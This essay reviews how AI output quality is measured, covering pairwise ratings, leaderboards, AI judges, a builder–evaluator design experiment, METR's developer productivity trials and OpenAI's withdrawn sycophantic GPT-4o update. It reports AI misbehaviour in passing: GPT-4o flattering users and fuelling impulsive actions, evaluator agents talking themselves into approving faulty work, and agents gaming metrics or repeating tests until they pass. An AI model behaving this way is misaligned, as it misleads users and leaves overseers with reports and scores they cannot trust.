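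Describing the ends of a scale may help raters, but it doesn't ensure that they agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked 10 AI safety researchers to rate research proposals from 1, the level of a typical language model's output, to 5, the level of a full-time researcher's. Before any discussion, the researchers' scores agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, colleagues from outside the pair agreed 68% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% when the two proposals' scores also differed by at least 2 points, though fewer than 20 comparisons met that condition.

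People may also agree about order while disagreeing about ratings. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) had 48 journal editors and editorial board members sort 120 short pitches for management research into four tiers. Agreement on the exact tier was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.307 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. The editors shared a rough sense of which pitches were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places.

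### Pairwise comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Asking which of two drafts is better avoids the boundaries altogether. The Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into one rating R for each draft. In the form that chess players know as Elo, it is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Software chooses the ratings that make the recorded choices most likely. If draft A leads draft B by d points, the probability that A wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A should therefore win about 64% of the time with a lead of 100 points and about 91% with a lead of 400. A draft that wins three comparisons in four leads by about 191 points.

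The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every draft's rating changes nothing, and no particular rating means "good enough". If five agents each design a booking page and all five hide the price, one page can still lead the others by 200 points. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, 2025) point out that people who label pairs of drafts for training usually can't reject both. The developer could add a page she already considers fit to release and see which drafts beat it, but she would have to judge that page without the ratings.

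The ratings also depend on who the judges are. Suppose 90% of travel agents prefer a compact page and 90% of ordinary guests prefer a spacious one. If half the judges are agents and half are guests, the pages get the same rating. If 80% of the judges are guests, the spacious page wins 74% of the time and is rated about 180 points higher.

A single rating per draft cannot represent circular preferences either. Suppose one judge ranks three pages A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, yet A beats B by two votes to one, and B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Ratings would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. If the judges compare every pair equally often, the model rates all three pages the same and predicts an even split for each pair. If they compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs,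 the model rates A about 100 points above B and 50 above C, even though most judges prefer C to A.

Rewards based on comparisons may also fail to show progress. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas. They had it write a group of ideas, compared each idea with all the others, and set its reward to the share of comparisons it won. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5 and does not rise as the ideas improve. The model can still learn, because better ideas earn higher rewards than the others in their group.

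### Public leaderboards

The best-known use of these ratings is LM Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for one. A strength of the votes is that they come from people with real requests, but they mix many reasons for liking an answer. Chakrabarty and colleagues included 1,959 of the site's comparisons in a benchmark of writing quality, and none of the AI systems they tested predicted more than 60% of the votes. The researchers suggest that the crowd's judgements are broader and perhaps noisier than professional writers' judgements.

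Crowds and experts may also want different things. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) used a language model to score texts for novelty and for pragmaticality, which is roughly whether an expression makes sense in its context. Novelty scores aligned with the preferences of both experts and crowds, but pragmaticality scores aligned only with those of crowds.

Length and formatting can raise a rating without improving the answer. If the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the votes, its length adds about 70 points to its rating. In 2024, LM Arena introduced style control, which estimates the effects of length, headings, bold text and lists along with the ratings and removes those effects. The correction is imperfect, since an answer may be longer because it covers more of what the visitor needed. It also does not account for agreeableness, which user approval can reward, as OpenAI found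 with a GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

Leaderboards are also subject to the optimizer's curse. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on LM Arena before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Meta also entered a version customised for human preference, which differed from the one it released. LM Arena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

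### What AI judges prefer

An AI judge can rate or compare every draft an agent produces, using any criteria or examples in its instructions, but irrelevant details can influence its judgements. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, the models' stated probabilities shifted by up to 25 percentage points.

As a precaution, evaluators usually ask the judge to compare the same two drafts twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count an answer as correct only if the judge is right both times. This makes some accuracy figures harder to interpret, because a judge that chooses at random scores 25% on average and one that always picks the first draft scores zero. Tong and colleagues tested an untrained small model that scored 5.3% by this standard, so its choices probably depended mostly on position, if it gave usable answers at all.

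AI judges can also favour AI writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues' benchmark contains 4,729 judgements from five datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each of four systems agreed with the human judgement, for three of the datasets and on average across all five. The researchers trained the writing model themselves.

| System | Human text against AI text | Two human texts | LM Arena votes | Average of five datasets |
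|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing model | 99.8 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| Detector of AI text | 100.0 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

In the pairs of human and AI text, GPT-4o chose the AI text more than nine times in ten. The AI-text detector was right every time, although it only estimates whether a machine wrote something. An evaluator can therefore do well on such pairs without being able to tell good prose from bad. When these pairs are excluded, the writing model's average falls from 74% to 68%. On pairs of human texts, the writing model was no better than o3.

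*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested existing reward models on pairs of texts that did not differ in grammar, factual accuracy or length, so the models could not use those differences as shortcuts. Their accuracy dropped by 42 percentage points, which suggests that they had mainly learned to detect errors.

Judges that give ratings can be too lenient. Gong and colleagues asked 11 leading models to identify the tier of each of their 120 management pitches, 30 from each tier. Average accuracy was 31.1%, where guessing would give 25%. Six of the models never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. The researchers blame training on human preferences, which pushes models towards agreeable assessments. Such models did much better when they only had to choose between two pitches. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the tier 38.8% of the time but picked the better of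 two pitches 77.3% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because guessing would get half the pairs right, but the model could plainly rank pitches better than its ratings showed.

### An evaluator for interface design

In March 2026 Anthropic published an account by the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran of his attempt to get better web design from Claude. He found that Claude produced safe, predictable layouts by default, and that agents praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre. He therefore used one agent to build each page and another to grade it. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

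Rajasekaran gave both agents four criteria. Design quality meant that the colours, type, layout and images formed a coherent whole. Originality required evidence of deliberate choices, so stock components and purple gradients over white cards failed. Craft covered technical matters such as spacing and contrast. Functionality covered whether users could work out what to do and complete their tasks. He gave more weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on the other two.

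The evaluator opened each page in a browser, used it, took screenshots, scored it against the criteria and wrote a critique. The builder then either refined its design or, if the scores were not improving, started again in a different style. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and lasted up to four hours. In one run, for an imaginary Dutch art museum, the ninth version was a polished but unsurprising dark page. The builder discarded it and made the tenth version a three-dimensional gallery that visitors explored by walking through doorways.

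Scores generally rose and then levelled off. Later versions tended to be better, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last. Even the first versions, which the builder made before receiving any critique, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria, so part of the improvement came from the written instructions rather than the grading. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in those instructions also made the designs look more alike, which he had not expected.

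The evaluator needed a good deal of human calibration. Rajasekaran gave it examples with detailed scores so that its judgements would match his. When he used the method for complete applications, early evaluators found real faults and then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. Over several rounds, he read their logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote the instructions. The evaluator still missed some awkward interactions and some bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly, and it couldn't hear the output of a music program.

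In one direct comparison, a single agent built a video-game editor whose games did not respond to the player, while a system with a planner, a builder and an evaluator produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. Each system was run only once, and the planner may have contributed as much to the better result as the evaluator. The account is based on one engineer's impressions, without blind comparisons or other judges. He had calibrated the evaluator to his own preferences, so his liking its choices is only weak evidence that other people would.

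### Learning what readers and writers prefer

With enough recorded choices, developers can train a model to predict preferences instead of describing them in instructions. *RLMR* (2025) describes one such model for writing. Each of its 200,000 training examples contained a prompt, two responses and a person's choice of the better one. The model learns to score each response separately so that the difference between two scores predicts the person's choice through the Bradley–Terry formula. It can then score new text without a person or a second response for comparison, but the zero point of its scale is still arbitrary.

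A model of this kind in *LitBench* (2025) matched human preferences between stories 78% of the time. *Beyond Correctness* points out that LitBench measures quality by Reddit votes, so the 78% is agreement with Reddit users. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) instead had professional screenwriters choose between the stories in 500 pairs and explain their choices.

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their scoring model on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs and professional writers' edits of them, treating each edited version as better than its original. To test the model, they had a language model produce 20 edits of each of 100 new drafts and discarded any edit that scored below its draft. Nine professional writers, three for each draft, then ranked the draft, a random remaining edit and the highest-scoring edit. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit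 and 2.26 for the draft.

Larger gaps between scores predicted writers' preferences more reliably. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less on the model's 10-point scale, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer could use these figures to decide which choices to leave to the model and which to show to a person.

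### Learning which research ideas to pursue

Research ideas are a harder test because it can take years to find out whether one was good. Tong and colleagues measured quality by citations. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching the papers in each pair by field and date, with one cited significantly more than the other. Their best model, given only titles and abstracts, picked the more cited paper in both orders of presentation 82.7% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 (81.6%). It did as well on papers published after its training data ended, and it also predicted which of two conference submissions reviewers had scored higher.

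Gong and colleagues object that citations build up over years and depend partly on a journal's prestige and an author's connections. They trained models to predict the tier of the journal that had published an idea. The best model was right on 59.2% of the management pitches, while the editors' majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches that produced a clear result. The correct answer was the journal's tier, and the pitches left out the methods and results that editors normally see, so this doesn't show that the model had better taste than the editors. Standards also change. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 was right on only 46.7% of the new pitches and put about 50% too many in the top tier.

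*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers directly. From the researchers' revised scores, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one person was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least 2 points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and the other leading models were not clearly better than chance. The human figure is high partly because Baig and colleagues kept only clear cases. From the recorded discussions, they attributed 17% of disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, which discussion can correct. They attributed another 21% to people giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, which more careful reading would not change.

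If good researchers differ in taste, each may need a separate model. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven quantum-computing researchers to make 15 choices each between research proposals, then tried to predict 10 more per researcher. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so no single ranking could match both. But learning from each person's choices raised the average score only from 0.680 to 0.693, a difference of about one of the 70 comparisons tested. Fifteen choices seem too few to learn much about one person's taste.

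### Whether the accuracy survives optimisation

These results are evidence that taste can be measured, at least in part. A model that predicts which paragraph a professional writer will prefer has learned part of what the writer knows, even if neither the writer nor the model can produce a rule for it. One of Gong and colleagues' experiments fits Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge especially well. Models that learned directly from examples scored 55% to 59%, while a model trained to reason in words before answering scored only 40.3%.

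Predicting choices between existing works is easier than guiding new work, however, because nobody wrote the existing works to score well on the model. In the test with nine writers, the writing model's scores remained useful for picking the best of 20 edits. Training optimizes for the scores much more strongly, and in the rubric experiments, quality could fall while the judge's score kept rising. If the writing model partly rewards the absence of typical signs of AI writing, a language model trained on its scores could learn to remove those signs without improving the prose.

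Tong and colleagues used their model of scientific taste as the reward in training a language model to propose follow-up ideas to published papers, then compared the results with its ideas from before the training. Three other AI models judged the trained version's idea to have more potential in 81.5% of 200 cases. But when the reward came from a judge that had not been trained on citations, the trained version still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the gain did not depend on taste learned from citations. The researchers acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas. The AI judges may also have shared preferences with the model that gave the rewards.

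Human judgements of the finished product would be better evidence, and *Rewarding Creativity* collected them for stories. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one can show that training helped, but not whether the model was better at an earlier stage of training. Researchers would need new human judgements at several points during training to find that out. For the writing model, they could check whether professional writers still prefer the higher-scoring passage 80% of the time when the scores differ by more than three points. If that figure fell towards 50%, further increases in the score would no longer be evidence of better writing.

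## When counts beat judgement, and how to use both

Checking a score against expert opinion makes sense only if the experts are more accurate than the score. For some questions, a simple formula is more accurate than a person with years of experience.

### Formulas against expert prediction

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting how people would turn out, and found that the formulas predicted better. The experts looked over the information and formed an overall impression, while the formulas combined information into a single number.

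Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* drew on 136 such comparisons and found that formulas almost always did as well as the experts or better. The average advantage was modest: Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* put it at about 10% in studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were substantially ahead in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Even when the two perform equally well, the formula is the better choice in practice because it costs almost nothing to apply.

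Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the formula doesn't need carefully chosen weights. In one of his examples, one applicant to graduate school has an entrance exam score of 750 and an average grade of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants score between 500 and 800 on the exam and have average grades between 3.0 and 4.0. A simple formula converts each figure to its position within its range, from 0 to 1, and adds the two with equal weight. The first applicant gets 0.83 + 0.30 = 1.13 and the second gets 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30, so the second ranks higher.

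Dawes tried an equal-weight sum of this kind at the University of Oregon, using exam scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how professors would later rate 111 students. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula with statistically fitted weights reached 0.38 when he tested it on students whose data had not been used to fit it. The admissions committee's ratings reached 0.19. None of the three predicted very well, and the committee's figure comes from only 23 students.

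Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did.

Experts are also inconsistent. Researchers fitted a formula to the past judgements of each of 29 clinical psychologists, and 26 of the formulas diagnosed patients better than the psychologists they were based on, probably because a formula applies a person's usual policy without the lapses. This is a point in favour of models that learn a designer's preferences from her choices.

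The developer could use the same method to decide which of the agent's changes to read first. She might give each change one point for touching the payment code, one for having no new test and one for editing more than ten files. After a few months, she could check whether she had undone the high-scoring changes more often than the others.

Without an outcome like that to check, nobody can tell whether the formula beats the expert. Dawes would have used a formula anyway. He wanted to select students for "professional self-actualization", which he could not define precisely and nobody could assess until at least 20 years after graduation, and he saw no reason to use intuition instead. His argument is reasonable where a higher value on each factor is a good sign regardless of the other values, as with past grades. Dawes gives this as a condition for such formulas to work well, and visual features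 such as wide margins often don't meet it.

The people or systems being scored must also not be working to raise the score. Counting can change what it measures even when no reward is attached. In one of Dawes's examples, couples recorded how often they made love and how often they argued, and the first number minus the second predicted their happiness. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, advises asking couples how happy they are before they start counting, because one woman looked at her totals and decided to get a divorce.

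### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

In early 2025 METR tested how well programmers could judge the effect of AI on their own speed. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each one.

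For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed they had needed 80, but they had actually needed about 119. The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but the gap between belief and measurement is large. Specialists in economics and machine learning predicted even larger savings than the developers did, of 39% and 38%.

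The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they were not poor judges of their work in general. But they did each task only once, either with AI allowed or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Random assignment provided that comparison. A count of lines would have misled them too, because they wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI.

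The result applies to experienced developers, large and mature projects, and the tools of early 2025, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In a trial the year before, 96 Google engineers did the same task, and AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide confidence interval (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*).

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than these estimates.

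The trial ran into difficulty because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half. The average saving is 35%, but if the developer submits only the first half, the measured saving will be 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

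*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of 6% in the combined sample and 5% to 25% for different groups of tasks and developers. The reanalysis can't include tasks that nobody submitted.

Surveys avoid that problem but again rely on people's estimates of their own work. In a survey of 349 technical workers, which METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more accurate or may have overcorrected. The developers in the 2025 trial misjudged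 their speed, but we can't infer from that how much people misjudge the effects of the much stronger tools of 2026.

### An update that did well in tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

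OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Automated test results generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease, and later called that decision wrong. Willison (2025) thought it was the biggest mistake in the episode.

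No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The A/B test was also a poor check on this update, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training rewards. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people could therefore do well in both training and the A/B test.

The testers had not identified the problem either. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not asked them to look for it, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. Their unease was a reason to investigate before releasing the model, though it was too vague to show what was wrong. OpenAI didn't report how often testers had misgivings about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell from this case how reliable such misgivings are.

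### Choosing between a number and an impression

Dawes's distinction between noticing things and adding them up helps explain both cases. METR's developers had to estimate an average over many tasks and compare it with work they had never done. OpenAI's testers only had to notice something about conversations they had just had, which people are much better placed to do.

The numbers also differed. METR measured time on tasks that developers chose before knowing whether they could use AI, and it paid them by the hour rather than for speed with or without AI. OpenAI measured approval after training the model partly to win it, and an answer that won approval was not necessarily a good one.

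A team should therefore trust a measurement over people's impressions when the question is about an amount, such as hours or failures, the comparison is fair, and nobody has been trying to move the number. It should take an expert's unease seriously when the expert has used the work and the numbers don't measure what seems wrong. The team can then delay the release and look for a way to test the complaint. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy, and says it will block a release based on impressions even when A/B tests look good.

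### A number as a minimum

A team can also reduce the incentive to chase a number by requiring a set level and giving no credit for exceeding it. The developer might require every payment test to pass and every page to load within two seconds. Once a page loads in 1.8 seconds, the agent gains nothing by removing the photographs to reach 1.2. A minimum also stops a good result in one area from making up for a serious fault in another. OpenAI uses some safety tests this way, so a model that fails them can't be released, however helpful it is.

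The agent can still reach the minimum by a shortcut, and it has no reason to exceed the minimum where doing so would matter. A strict minimum such as zero warnings also puts as much pressure on the agent to lower the count as an instruction to reduce it would. Repeated attempts weaken the check further. If a page that is too slow passes a timing test one time in five by luck, an agent that runs the test ten times has an 89% chance of at least one pass. The developer could instead require the average of ten runs to pass.

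### Two measures that pull against each other

A second number can show whether improving the first has made something else worse. *How to Be Wrong*, a lesson on measuring AI tools, recommends tracking both how often a team releases software and the share of its changes that fail. A team that releases more often by skipping its checks should see a larger share of its changes fail.

Such pairs have revealed problems that a count of output would have missed. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* cites an analysis of 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up greatly but temporarily, while complexity and warnings rose and stayed high. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports a similar finding from DORA, a research programme on software delivery, which linked AI adoption to more output and greater instability. People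 still have to judge how much instability to accept for the extra output.

A team can also improve its release frequency and failure rate without improving its work. Suppose it makes 20 releases a month, of which two fail. It then splits each release into the real change and a trivial one, such as a corrected comma. It now makes 40 releases, still with two failures, so its release frequency doubles and its failure rate falls from 10% to 5%. Counting failures instead of using the failure rate would show no improvement, but faults that neither measure covers would go undetected either way.

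When the measures are rewards in training, their relative weights also matter. OpenAI believes that its main reward had been limiting sycophancy, and that the changes in the April update, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, weakened that reward's influence.

### A measure the agent never sees

Held-out tests prevent the most direct kind of gaming, in which the agent fits its work to the cases it can see.

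Hidden tests give less protection against the person who runs the agent. Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of the agent's instructions and keeps the one whose code passes the most of 100 hidden tests. If all 20 versions would pass 80% in the long run and their scores differ only by independent luck, the winner will still pass about 87% on average. She can correct for this by testing the winner once on a separate set of tests that she didn't use to choose it.

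Hiding a measure also does little good if it misses the same problems as the visible one. OpenAI's A/B test, for example, had the same weakness as the thumbs-up rewards. A better hidden measure would track something different, such as whether guests who completed a booking later phoned the hotel to correct it.

### Blind review of a random sample

People can judge things that no test covers. They can't carefully read everything that agents produce, but they can read a sample. If the sample is random, neither the agent nor a developer can choose the best examples to show. Hiding who or what wrote each change, and how well it scored, keeps that information from influencing reviewers.

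Suppose an agent made 600 changes last month. The developer picks 30 at random and sends them to reviewers without saying where they came from. The reviewers reject three. The estimated rejection rate is 3/30, or 10%, which suggests they would reject about 60 of the 600 changes.

The 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 27%, so the reviewers might have rejected as few as 13 or as many as 160 of the 600. A sample of 30 would contain three or more rejections only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were about 2%, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were about 27%.

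This is enough to reject a claim that half the changes are unacceptable, or that practically all of them are fine, but not to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 20%. If the reviewers reject one change in 30 next month, the developer can't conclude that the agent has improved, because a drop from three to one could easily be chance. Even a sample of 30 with no rejections would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. Reviewing 120 changes and rejecting 12 would narrow the interval to about 5% to 17%, but it would take four times the work.

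A small sample also often misses rare, serious faults. If six of the 600 changes contain a serious fault, a random sample of 30 will miss all six about 73% of the time. The developer should therefore review every change to the payment code and sample the rest, but keep the two groups separate when she estimates the rate.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for reviewers who miss faults or reject good work over style. Adding some trusted human-written changes to the sample, as METR did in its study of maintainers, helps show how strict the reviewers are.

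Becker and colleagues similarly checked 54 screen recordings from their own trial for cheating and found three cases. If those recordings were typical, the rate was about 6%, with an interval from 1% to 15%. Cheating on that scale is unlikely to account for the slowdown.

### A report that says what nobody checked

The developer's morning report gave counts of warnings, lines of code and closed items. In a more useful report, she might read that two guests can no longer book the same room, and find a recording of two browsers trying to do it. She might also learn that the agent changed how the site stores dates but tested this only for guests in Britain, and that nobody has tried the new calendar with a screen reader. She could watch the recording in a minute and would know what to check next. She would also be less likely to assume from good counts that the site was finished.

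METR's follow-up is a good model. METR gives the estimates with their intervals, explains which developers and tasks are missing, and concludes that its central estimate is probably "a bad proxy for the real productivity impact". After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to list known limitations even for smaller updates.

But nobody can list a problem they haven't thought of. OpenAI could have described every test it ran on the April update without realising that the missing test mattered. Agents also leave out faults they could have reported. If a company rewarded them for admitting limitations, they might learn to add the same harmless admissions to every report, as the medical model learned to add disclaimers. The recording is safer evidence than the description because the developer can see what happened.

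### What review costs, and when a count is enough

If a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each change, a sample of 30 takes 10 hours and all 600 take 200 hours. At the $150 an hour that METR paid its developers in the first trial, the sample costs $1,500 and the full set costs $30,000. Losing the work that reviewers could have done instead may matter more, particularly where review is already the bottleneck. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* cites a study in which experienced developers took on 6.5% more code review and their own productivity fell by 19%.

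Review is worth paying for when the average loss it prevents exceeds its cost. At these rates, one review costs $50. Suppose a change to the payment code has a 2% chance of causing $5,000 of damage, and a reviewer would catch 70% of such faults. The review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.7 × $5,000 = $70, which is more than it costs. A change to the colour of an internal page might have a 10% chance of needing a $10 correction. Even a perfect review would save an average of only $1, so the developer can rely on an automatic check instead.

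The sums are rough because she has to guess the chance of a fault, and she may learn little about rare faults from a sample. They also leave out harm that money doesn't repair, such as a blind guest being unable to book. The stakes are most clearly low when a mistake is easy to notice and undo.

A count is also enough when the count itself is the goal. If the hotel moves and its old address appears on 63 pages, the developer wants the number of pages with the old address to reach zero. An agent could reach zero by deleting pages, so she should also check that all 63 still exist and show the new address. A script can do that in a second, and a designer's opinion would add nothing.
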